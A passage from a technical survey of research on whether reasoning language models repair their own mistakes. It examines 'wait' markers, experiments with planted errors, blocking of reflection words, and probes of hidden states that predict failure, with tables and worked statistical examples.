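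| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with "wait" | 100 | 600 | 700 |
| Wrong to right | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Right to wrong | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Right confirmed | 90 | 108 | 198 |
| Wrong kept | 5 | 408 | 413 |
| Final accuracy with "wait" | 95% | 30% | 39% |
| Final accuracy without "wait" | 90% | 20% | 68% |

The second looks raised accuracy on both problems. But overall, rollouts with "wait" were right far less often than those without it, because most rollouts with "wait" were attempts at the hard problem. If the second looks had changed nothing, the model would still have written "wait" in 700 rollouts, and 30 per cent of those would have been right.

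Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but a model may still write "wait" mainly in attempts that have already gone wrong. Suppose half of its initial results are right, it writes "wait" after every wrong one and no right ones, and it repairs 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 50 to 65 per cent, but attempts with "wait" are right only 30 per cent of the time, while attempts without it are always right. "Wait" therefore appears more harmful when a model is better at reserving it for failing rollouts. Researchers can avoid this bias by recording the result before the model writes "wait", or by inserting the error themselves, as Tsui (2025) did.

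### Changes of strategy in a million responses

In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026) tested whether "aha moments" help. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle, and to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on mathematics. At up to 20 checkpoints, they sampled eight responses to each test problem at each of four temperatures, which set how random the sampling is. They collected just over a million responses in total.

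A response counted as containing a shift only if it included a cue such as "wait" or "actually" and GPT-4o judged that the model had changed its strategy. Shifts appeared in 6.3 per cent of responses. For the 1.5B model, 2.6 per cent of responses with a shift were correct, compared with 16.4 per cent of those without one.

Much of that gap comes from combining the three tasks. The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, and about 83 per cent of its shifts occurred on those puzzles. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4 per cent with a shift and 32.7 per cent without one. Controlling for the problem and the temperature shrank the gap from 18.3 to 8.3 points, so differences between problems seem to explain more than half of it. The rest could mean that shifts did harm, or that they occurred in attempts that were already failing. On crosswords, the same analysis showed no clear effect.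 Shifts didn't become more helpful on any task as training progressed.

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable inference and not a mechanism for self-correction. Their results show that a shift is a poor sign of success, but they don't rule out repairs. Their definition of a shift probably excludes small repairs, since a model that writes 28 + 13 = 31 and then "wait, 41" hasn't changed its strategy. The paper also gives two very different shift rates for DeepSeek-R1, at most 0.25 per cent in one analysis and 4.96 per cent in another, and both are low for a model that so often reconsiders its work.

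The test conditions were also unusual. The mathematics prompt limited responses to 750 tokens, which left little room to start again. It also told the model to repeat its steps if it found an error, and the crossword prompt supplied the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider," so some of the shifts were not fully spontaneous.

### Why triggered second looks did better

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro then prompted reconsideration themselves. After each response, they queried the model again with the same settings and an added cue: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2 to 40.6 per cent, with 50,574 wrong answers corrected and 23,500 right answers made wrong. On crosswords, accuracy rose by only 0.45 percentage points, with 5,380 answers corrected and 5,004 made wrong.

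The main difference from spontaneous shifts is that the researchers chose the moment. They gave the cue after every response, so the comparison doesn't depend on which rollouts the model interrupted. Comparing each pair of answers, before and after the second look, also reveals repairs that a correlation would hide.

Uncertainty helps explain the rest. The gains from triggered shifts were larger in high-entropy responses, which are more likely to contain an error to repair. But on mathematics, the model's own shifts were less common in those responses, so they tended to occur where reconsidering was less likely to help. Even among the most uncertain fifth of responses, those with a spontaneous shift were 7.4 points less accurate than those without one. This difference was no longer statistically detectable after controlling for the problem, entropy and stage of training.

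These gains don't require the model to notice which answers are wrong. On mathematics, the second pass corrected about 23 per cent of the wrong answers and spoiled about 23 per cent of the right ones. Accuracy rose because there were initially twice as many wrong answers as right ones. The paired results also compare the cued second attempt with the first attempt, not with a second attempt without the cue, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

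### Checks that overturn a correct result

Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, uses the term "Oops Moment" for the opposite of a repair, in which the model reaches a correct result and then changes it to a wrong one during an unnecessary check. The team saw this while training Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO directly from the base model, and describes it as prevalent. In one rollout, the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check...", introduced a condition about non-isomorphic cycle graphs and finished with a wrong answer of 15. In another, it abandoned valid reasoning after writing "However, re-examining the problem..." and confidently gave a wrong answer of 17.

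Such examples show that second looks can do harm, but their net effect also depends on how often they repair mistakes. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted both harms and repairs for triggered second passes, but the balance may differ for checks a model starts itself.

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) distinguish reactive corrections, which follow a visible contradiction or failed check, from proactive ones, in which the model questions a step although no error has surfaced. They used GPT-5 to classify successful corrections by four reasoning models, and 22 to 35 per cent were proactive. But on average, only 24 per cent of the models' proactive doubts occurred in reasoning that was wrong.

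That low precision depends heavily on how often the reasoning is wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts have gone wrong, and the model doubts 16 of those and 48 of the 80 sound ones. Its precision is 16 / 64, or 25 per cent, even though it doubts a larger share of the failing attempts than of the sound ones. If it then repairs six answers and spoils two, accuracy rises from 80 to 84 per cent. A model that doubted every attempt would have a precision of 20 per cent even if it couldn't detect errors at all, so precision alone can't show whether a model notices failure.

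### Doubt as information

Kim and colleagues describe "wait" as one way for a model to express uncertainty in words. On their account, a model's reasoning can drift from the correct answer while each step still looks coherent, so no contradiction appears to prompt a correction. Writing "I'm not sure this is right" adds the doubt to the prefix, where it can influence what the model writes next. Correcting the mistake is a separate action that may not follow.

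One experiment used failed rollouts from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base. Each rollout was cut after 20, 50, 80 or 90 per cent of its length, and the model continued either directly or after a sentence such as "Wait, is that correct?" The added sentence didn't identify the mistake, but it recovered about 15 per cent of the failed rollouts. When the cut came at 90 per cent, the model almost never recovered without the sentence, so fresh sampling can't explain the recoveries there. Because the experiment used only failures, it can't show how many correct answers the same sentence would have spoiled. According to *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, adding "Wait," also helps models identify errors when they are only partway through pretraining.

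Kim and colleagues also prove a result about occasional doubts. Let H₀ be the model's initial uncertainty about the answer, measured as entropy. Suppose that while uncertainty remains above a threshold η, each token expresses doubt with probability at least ρ, and each such token lowers the uncertainty by at least δ. Then

expected tokens to reach η ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

If uncertainty starts at 2 bits, the threshold is 0.1 bits, and one token in 100 expresses doubt and removes 0.1 bits, the bound is 1.9 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 1,900 tokens. The bound holds even if no visible error appears.

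But the proof assumes that every expression of doubt is informative, which is the claim that most needs testing. The entropy of the model's predictions also measures only how certain the model is, and a model can become certain of a wrong answer. The proof further assumes that internal uncertainty has no effect until the model writes it down, which is doubtful because later tokens can draw on hidden states computed at earlier positions. The recovery experiment is better evidence that written doubt can help than the theorem is.

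### Before and after the answer becomes likely

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) examined where "wait" occurs as a solution develops, beginning with the probability of different words at the start of a paragraph. For R1-32B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples from DeepSeek-R1, the average probability of "Wait" was 15.4 per cent in correct rollouts and 25.8 per cent in incorrect ones. For "Therefore", the figures were 4.1 and 1.6 per cent. These averages combine questions of different difficulty, so they have the same flaw as the example with one easy and one hard problem.

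The researchers then cut the reasoning at successive points, prompted the model to answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct answer. In rollouts that reached that answer, the probability often rose suddenly. They placed this jump where the average over the next four steps most exceeded the average over the previous four. They called a "wait" before the jump a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". After a rethink, the model tended to explore another idea or extend the current one, while after a recall it mostly rechecked a result it had already found.

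Recalls are therefore mostly cases where a second look confirms a right result. The count of corrections includes them, but they repair nothing. Rethinks are harder to classify, because when the model gives the correct answer a low probability, it may have made a mistake or may not have finished the calculation. In the primes problem, the model could give 77 a low probability at the running total of 28 even though every sum so far was right.

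Hwang and colleagues compared R1-32B with s1.1-32B, which had the same base model but learned from only about 1,000 reasoning examples. S1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks, but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 points within 384 tokens. The small set of examples apparently taught s1.1 to write "wait" but not to follow it with reasoning as useful as R1-32B's. The researchers call their analysis correlational because a "wait" shortly before a jump may have caused it or only accompanied progress already under way.

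### Blocking the words

Blocking words such as "wait" can show whether the words themselves matter. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) prevented models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "alternatively", "check" and a dozen other words by setting their logits to large negative values before sampling each token. They ran each test five times, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per response. The table shows accuracy before and after blocking.

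| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

The models wrote much less with little overall change in accuracy. Some of the accuracy gains may come from the length limit, because Wang and colleagues counted unfinished responses as wrong and shorter responses were less likely to reach the limit. Two models that process images also wrote less, but their accuracy usually fell. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's accuracy on the visual reasoning benchmark EMMA-mini fell by 7.3 points while its responses became 60 per cent shorter.

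Models can still check their work when words like "wait" are blocked. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-32B rejected an invalid root and checked its solution against both original equations despite the block. Without the block, it had derived essentially the same algebra five times. The experiment therefore shows that many written rechecks are unnecessary, but not that models can do without checking.

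Smaller Qwen3 models, trained by distillation from larger ones, depended more on the words. They lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Kim and colleagues also blocked nine words of doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and performance fell by around 10 per cent. The models sometimes expressed doubt in other ways, so the researchers fine-tuned models on 800 correct solutions that the models themselves had written when told not to express doubt. The larger distilled model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent. Such training can change more than expressions of doubt, but the drop is too large to dismiss those expressions as padding in every model.

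Hwang and colleagues' blocking experiment shows that a word can predict failure and still be useful. For R1-32B, blocking the words most associated with wrong answers, including "Wait" and "Alternatively", lowered average accuracy from 81.0 to 77.3 per cent. Blocking the words most associated with right answers lowered it only to 80.2. QwQ-32B showed a similar pattern, but its blocked words included "the" and "this", so its drop in accuracy is weak evidence about reflection.

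### Recovery from detected failures

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) compared recovery as a whole in thinking models, such as Olmo 3 Think, and in instruct models. They studied 15,282 responses from 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Self-correction appeared in roughly 21 to 55 per cent of the thinking models' responses, against 3 to 15 per cent of the instruct models'.

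GPT-4o received the question, the correct answer and the full response, and marked which of seven kinds of failure the response contained. For text models, these were invalid inferences, factual errors, misread context, gaps in knowledge, skipped steps, reasoning constructed to fit an answer, and lucky guesses. Among responses with at least one marked failure, the recovery rate is the percentage that still ended with the right answer.

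| Benchmark | Thinking models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge in 14 fields) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical reasoning) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

A model can have a high recovery rate without repairing many mistakes. A lucky guess is a right answer with wrong reasoning, so it always counts as a recovery. The rate also rises with overall accuracy. Responses without a marked failure were right 96 to 99 per cent of the time, so the judge must have marked a failure in nearly all wrong ones. If it marked every wrong response and 15 per cent of right ones, a model with 80 per cent accuracy would have a recovery rate of 12 / 32, or 38 per cent, while one with 60 per cent accuracy would have a rate of 9 / 49, or 18 per cent. A difference in accuracy could therefore produce a gap like the one on MATH-500, even if the models repaired mistakes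 equally often.

The result on LogiQA2 has a similar explanation. Instruct models were more accurate there (58.4 against 54.1 per cent) but skipped necessary steps in more of their responses (34.2 against 20.3 per cent). Nyandwi and colleagues attribute the instruct models' advantage to shortcuts that worked. The judge counts a skipped step as a failure, so a shortcut that reaches the right answer raises the recovery rate even though the model had nothing to repair.

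Their comparison of responses to the same question gives better evidence. They sampled eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems from the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3-4B. Responses with self-correction were more accurate than those without it, by 27 points for the thinking model and 8 points for the instruct model. Responses that expressed uncertainty were about as accurate as the others for the thinking model, but 9 points less accurate for the instruct model.

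This helps reconcile the findings on markers with those on recovery. An expression of doubt can precede any of the four outcomes, and many doubts concern work that is already right. The two within-problem results differ in sign, but they measure different events. Nyandwi and colleagues define self-correction as requiring the model to revise or correct an earlier step, which makes it closer to a completed repair than to a marker, and a better predictor of success. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro counted changes of strategy, in models with much less room to finish a new attempt.

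The 27-point advantage may still be too high, because the judge knew the correct answer and may have been more likely to call a revision a correction when it led to that answer. Knowing the answer seems to have affected other labels too. Text responses whose confidence the judge thought matched their reasoning well were right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for the rest. The evidence that reconsidering an answer repairs some mistakes is stronger in the experiments with added cues, where the researchers knew the answer was wrong before the model reconsidered it. It is much less certain whether models start such repairs on their own at the right moments.

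## Recovery from errors planted by experimenters

To test whether a model repairs mistakes, a researcher can insert one into the model's own response. In the primes problem, the researcher would let the model write as far as the running total of 28, add the line "28 + 13 = 31", and have the model continue as if it had written that line. The researcher can then measure recovery by comparing how often these responses still reach 77 with the model's accuracy when no error is inserted.

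Planting an error avoids the bias in comparing rollouts with and without a spontaneous "wait", and it disturbs the model less than it may seem to. These models are transformers, which compute their hidden states from the text alone. A planted 31 therefore produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, as a 31 the model sampled at that point.

The choice of errors distorts the measured recovery rate. Suppose a model performs 99 easy additions, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of error, and one hard addition with a 50 per cent chance. It repairs 90 per cent of its errors on the easy additions and 10 per cent on the hard one. Most of its natural errors occur on the hard addition, so it repairs only about 23 per cent of them overall. A researcher who plants errors at random would nearly always pick an easy addition, and would measure a recovery rate of about 89 per cent.

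Planted text can also make recovery harder than it would naturally be. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes seven kinds of interruption at fixed points in a model's own reasoning, and reports that both wrong content and changes of style can impair recovery.

A correct final answer doesn't prove that the model repaired the planted line, because the model may have ignored the line and solved the problem from scratch. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models often answer correctly after an error has corrupted their reasoning. One of its tests hides the question, so the model has to answer from the corrupted reasoning alone.

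### The same error in the user's turn and in the model's

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) separated these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. A model that corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response has the knowledge and isn't using it.

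The benchmark has three sets of problems. The easiest set contains trivial mistakes, such as answering that 1 + 1 is 3. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning mistake into solutions to school mathematics problems. For the third, Tsui selected solutions to harder problems in which a language model had made a genuine mistake. The table shows the average percentage of correct final answers for 14 models that don't write long reasoning before answering.

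| Problems | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions (286) | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics (1,313) | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics (448) | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

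On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached the right answer in 65.2 per cent of cases when the error was in the user's turn and 1.9 per cent when it was in its own. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 97 per cent (1 − 1.9 / 65.2). The average blind spot over all models and problem sets was 64.5 per cent. Tsui separately tested Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025, which corrected 99.7 per cent of trivial errors in the user's turn and 42.7 per cent of those in its own.

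Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 per cent without any training, so the models could already correct most of these errors. But every response in the benchmark contains an error, so the test can't show how many correct answers "Wait" would have made wrong, or whether the models had detected anything before "Wait" appeared.

The position of the error may explain part of the effect. In the trivial set, the planted text is a complete answer, so the most natural next token is the end-of-turn marker, and adding "Wait" prevents the model from stopping there. When the error is in the user's message, the model has a new turn to respond. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

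### Reasoning models and their training data

Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were slightly better at correcting errors in their own turn. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers after an error in the model's turn, averaged over the three problem sets. Qwen3-32B can run with long reasoning off or on, using the same weights.

| Without long reasoning | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart | Accuracy |
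|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7 | 90.2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 90.8 |
| phi-4 | 32.5 | 70.1 | phi-4-reasoning-plus | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 4.5 | 79.3 | Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 89.4 |

The Qwen3 model went through GRPO, yet it almost never corrected itself with reasoning switched off. Whatever RL taught it about correction evidently depended on the format of the conversation.

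Tsui traces the blind spot to supervised training data. In five common datasets for models without long reasoning, the median example contained no correction markers, while in two datasets of reasoning text the medians were 30 and 170. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76.0 per cent. On school mathematics, its accuracy after an error in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent. Over 98 per cent of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model had learned something more general than how to correct mathematical errors.

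This kind of training doesn't always remove the blind spot. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs had almost no blind spot on the harder mathematics, but it corrected only 46.2 per cent of trivial errors in its own turn, compared with 90.6 per cent of those in the user's turn.

### The models' own errors

Tsui warns that the 64.5 per cent figure reflects the controlled design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in deployment. He also collected mistakes that three models had made and left uncorrected, then presented each model with its own mistakes as if a user had written them. The models reached the right answer in 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of cases. This range is a lower bound on the share of uncorrected errors that the models had the knowledge to fix. The remaining errors may reflect missing knowledge or a failure to use it.

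These rates are far below those for planted errors. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct corrected 89.5 per cent of the planted school mathematics errors when they came from a user, but only 6.4 per cent of its own mathematical errors. Its own errors came from harder problems on average, and leaving out the two hardest sources raised the figure to 12.5 per cent. A large gap remains, as one would expect if models make most of their mistakes where they are least able to see what is wrong.

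### What the role of the speaker changes

To find out how the speaker's role affects correction, Tsui recorded activations at the last token of each error, both when the error was in the model's own turn and when it was in the user's. The average difference gives a direction in activation space that separates the two cases. In two models, he subtracted this direction from the activations in one layer while the error was in the model's own turn, which made them more like the activations for a user's error.

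On school mathematics, this raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 1.9 to 25.8 per cent, while a random change of the same size left it at 1.9. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy rose from 19.0 to 31.4 per cent, compared with 19.1 per cent under the random change. Adding "Wait" also helped both models but barely moved their activations along this direction, so it must work mostly through another mechanism.

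The experiment is good evidence that the speaker's role influences whether a model corrects an error. It doesn't identify a signal for the error itself, because both conditions contain the same errors and the subtraction removes what they share. In *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026) claim to derive both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait" from how errors grow through a model's activations, but their proof for "Wait" reaches the opposite inequality to the one in their theorem.

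### Recognising unhelpful reasoning and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, planted longer passages at the start of a model's reasoning. They used four types:

- uninformative rambling with no content specific to the problem
- irrelevant reasoning that solves a completely different question
- misdirecting reasoning that solves a slightly altered version of the question
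- incorrect reasoning that addresses the right question but reaches a wrong answer

The main tests put questions from mathematics, science and programming to five models of 7 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. In one test, the researchers showed a model the question and the passage and asked whether the passage was helpful. In the other, they put the passage into the model's own reasoning and let the model continue.

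The larger models identified irrelevant passages almost perfectly, but the same kind of passage sharply reduced their accuracy when it appeared in their own reasoning. In the worst case across all types of passage, accuracy fell 92 per cent from its original level. Incorrect reasoning was hard to identify and to recover from. The models were much worse at judging whether a solution containing it was right than at solving the question from scratch.

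This gap doesn't show that a model noticed the planted error and carried on anyway. The identification test specified what to look for, for example whether the passage solved the given question or a different one. A model may be able to make that comparison when asked but never make it while solving a problem.

Larger models also recovered less well from short irrelevant passages, which contained only the first 10 per cent of the reasoning about another question. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times the largest model's, and two other model families showed a similar pattern. The difference shrank with longer passages, and the models did about equally badly with complete ones.

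Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's successful responses to short irrelevant passages and 30 of its failures. In 16 of the successes, the model stopped and recognised that it was working on the wrong question. It also re-evaluated its work in 29 of the 30 failures, but only checked a step within the irrelevant reasoning.

Explicit prompts to reconsider helped only to a limited extent. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 points. Ending the passage with "But wait, let me think again" added 15 to 34 points after incorrect reasoning and complete misdirecting passages, and 2 to 13 points in the other cases. Even with the larger gains, accuracy reached at most about half its level without the planted passage.

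### Distractions at five positions

Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, ruled out problem difficulty as an explanation for failure by testing 15 reasoning models on 200 mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts. They cut each model's reasoning at one of five positions, added the words "Wait. Let me think", and inserted the first fifth of the same model's reasoning about another question. The inserted text was a distraction and did not add a false step to the original solution. Recovery meant returning to the original question and answering it correctly.

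The average recovery rate was 74.9 per cent. The table shows how it varied with the point at which the distraction began.

| Position in the original reasoning | Average of 15 models | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-32B | AM-Thinking-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.9 | 97.0 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 16.5 |
| 20% | 76.7 | 99.5 | 74.5 | 70.5 | 29.0 |
| 40% | 80.0 | 99.0 | 88.5 | 78.5 | 36.5 |
| 60% | 80.6 | 98.5 | 81.0 | 90.5 | 41.0 |
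| 80% | 81.1 | 98.0 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 44.0 |

AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average of the 15 models on ordinary mathematics benchmarks but the second-lowest recovery rate. Recovery was hardest at the start, before the model had written anything of its own. Models usually open their reasoning by restating the question, and when Li and Goyal kept that first paragraph, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate at the start rose from 21.0 to 74.5 per cent, even though the question was already in the prompt and the restatement added no information.

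In a further experiment, the researchers trained small models on solutions from three teacher models. Students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than students of the other two, although all the solutions were correct and the students' benchmark scores were similar. GRPO then closed this gap, improving the AM-Thinking-32B students' recovery by 15.3 to 28.9 per cent and their benchmark scores by 5.4 to 7.6 per cent.

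Li and Goyal suggest that RL helps because the model encounters its own failed attempts and earns a reward when it recovers. This explanation agrees with the theoretical case for on-policy training, but they didn't test it. RL may instead have made the students better at keeping to the question. Across the 15 existing models, those trained with RL had no consistent advantage over those trained by imitation.

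### Small changes to the opening of a solution

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They had each of seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then introduced an error, for example by changing 1.5 to 15 or replacing multiplication with division, and the original model completed the solution. They repeated the test with altered openings that a different model had written. The table gives accuracy for six of the models.

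| Model | GSM8K, undisturbed | GSM8K, own opening altered | GSM8K, other model's opening altered | MATH-500, undisturbed | MATH-500, own opening altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |
| QwQ-32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
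| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |

R1 recovered from nearly all the errors. The other models lost an average of 61.6 points on GSM8K when the error was in their own opening. But several models that hadn't been trained to write long reasoning sometimes explicitly corrected the altered line, and others used the right value without comment.

QwQ's accuracy fell to 24.0 per cent when another model had written the opening. Silver and colleagues found that QwQ often didn't begin its usual self-questioning after text in an unfamiliar style, so training may have tied its ability to correct errors to a particular style of writing. In Li and Goyal's tests, models recovered from other models' distractions about as often as from their own, but those other models also wrote long reasoning.

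### Explaining the disagreement

The two papers' results conflict less than their titles suggest. Tsui, like Silver and colleagues, tested Llama 3.3 70B and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on school mathematics with an error in the model's own turn. The Llama model's accuracy was 27.5 per cent in Tsui's test and 43.1 per cent in Silver and colleagues', and the Qwen model's was 58.0 and 41.8 per cent. Tsui finds that models correct errors in their own turn much less often than errors from a user, whereas Silver and colleagues stress that models sometimes correct errors without being prompted.

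For reasoning models, the type and position of the planted text matter more. R1 recovered from a wrong number early in a solution, when it still had most of the work to do and could check the number against the question. Yang and colleagues planted text at the start of the reasoning, where Li and Goyal found the lowest recovery rates. Some of Yang's passages were complete solutions to the wrong question.

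The effect of model size also depends on where the distraction is placed. In Li and Goyal's results, the Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters recovered from 97.0, 71.0 and 32.5 per cent of distractions at the start, but from 98.5, 91.5 and 81.0 per cent of those placed 60 per cent of the way through. Among the Qwen models trained on R1's outputs, the 7-billion-parameter model recovered more often than the 32-billion one at the start but less often at 60 per cent. Larger models therefore seem to depend more on how their reasoning begins, but they don't have a general weakness in recovery. Nyandwi and colleagues found that natural recovery rates also vary, mainly with the benchmark.

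The planted-error results fit a set of narrower abilities better than a general ability to detect errors, which should work wherever the text departs from the question, whoever appears to have written it. Many models can repair a wrong number or return to a question they have restated, but may still continue for thousands of tokens with a solution to a different problem. These experiments measure only what the model writes, so a model that fails to recover may still have encoded the error in its hidden states.

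Most of these tests also lack a control in which the researcher plants a correct line, such as 28 + 13 = 41, and counts how often the model rechecks it. Without that control, it is hard to distinguish a model that detects errors from one that rechecks everything. Yang and colleagues leave unnecessary re-evaluation to future work.

Success on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones even after training. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) used supervised training to teach a model to correct errors that researchers had inserted into solutions. These errors covered the overall range of real ones. The model learned to correct the planted errors reliably, but not the errors it tended to make itself, which depended on context.

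## What hidden states reveal about a failing rollout

Even when a model carries on after an error, its hidden states may differ from those that would have followed a correct line. Researchers use probes to look for such differences, and several teams have reported that hidden states predict failure well. Much of that success seems to come from detecting that a problem is hard, and there is weaker evidence that hidden states show whether the current attempt is failing.

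### Training and testing a probe

To train a probe, researchers collect rollouts with known outcomes and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token position. This is a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. A linear probe turns it into a probability of failure:

P(failure) = σ(w · h + b)

The vector w has one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ is the function that DPO uses to convert a margin into a probability. Training adjusts w and b to fit the known outcomes, while the language model stays unchanged. Some researchers use a small neural network instead of a linear formula.

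The researchers then test the probe on new rollouts. If attempts at the same problem appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can do well by memorising which problems the model usually fails. Careful researchers therefore keep all attempts at a problem in the same set. But a probe can still learn general signs that a problem is hard and use them on problems it hasn't seen.

The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random failure above a random success. Suppose it gives three failures scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successes scores of 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a failure with a success, and the failure scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so researchers also check calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a probe gives 100 answers an 80 per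 cent chance of being right and 74 are right, the gap is 0.06. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps over the range of predictions.

### Whether an intermediate answer is right

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, probed the intermediate answers in a model's reasoning. They used five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and QwQ-32B, on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. They split the reasoning into pieces, starting a new one at each paragraph that contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted any answer from each piece and compared it with the correct one. They merged pieces without an answer into a neighbouring piece, and gave the probe the last layer's hidden state at each piece's final token.

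The AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 0.84 on MATH, 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.67 on the logic puzzles. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was above 0.9 on AIME problems. Many of the selected probes were linear. With the Llama model, a probe trained on MATH worked just as well on GSM8K, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on the logic puzzles. Calibration was generally good, with errors of 0.01 to 0.14 when the training and test problems came from the same dataset.

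The team also tested hidden states from before the model wrote the answer. At the end of a piece, the probe classified 79 per cent of the Llama model's answers correctly. Its accuracy was 14 per cent lower a tenth of the way through the piece, 10 per cent lower halfway through and 5 per cent lower near the end. Some information about the answer is therefore available early, and more appears just before the model writes it.

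Zhang and colleagues then ended the reasoning once the probe's confidence in an intermediate answer passed a threshold, and kept that answer. This reduced generated tokens by up to 24 per cent without lowering accuracy. They conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but don't use this information efficiently.

However, the probe could produce this saving without detecting anything about the particular attempt. If a model nearly always solves easy problems with its first answer, a rule that stops early on easy problems will save many tokens and lose little accuracy. The probe may be detecting a wrong answer, a hard problem or both, and an AUROC calculated over many problems doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

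### Two tasks and an AUROC of 0.90

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks. The same agent attempted each task ten times, succeeding nine times on the first and once on the second. A predictor could ignore what happens in each attempt and simply assign it the task's failure rate, 0.1 for the first task and 0.9 for the second.

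The 20 runs contain ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

- In 81 pairs, the failure comes from the second task and the success from the first, so the predictor ranks them correctly.
- In one pair, the failure comes from the first task and the success from the second, so the ranking is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and have the same score. Each tie counts as half.

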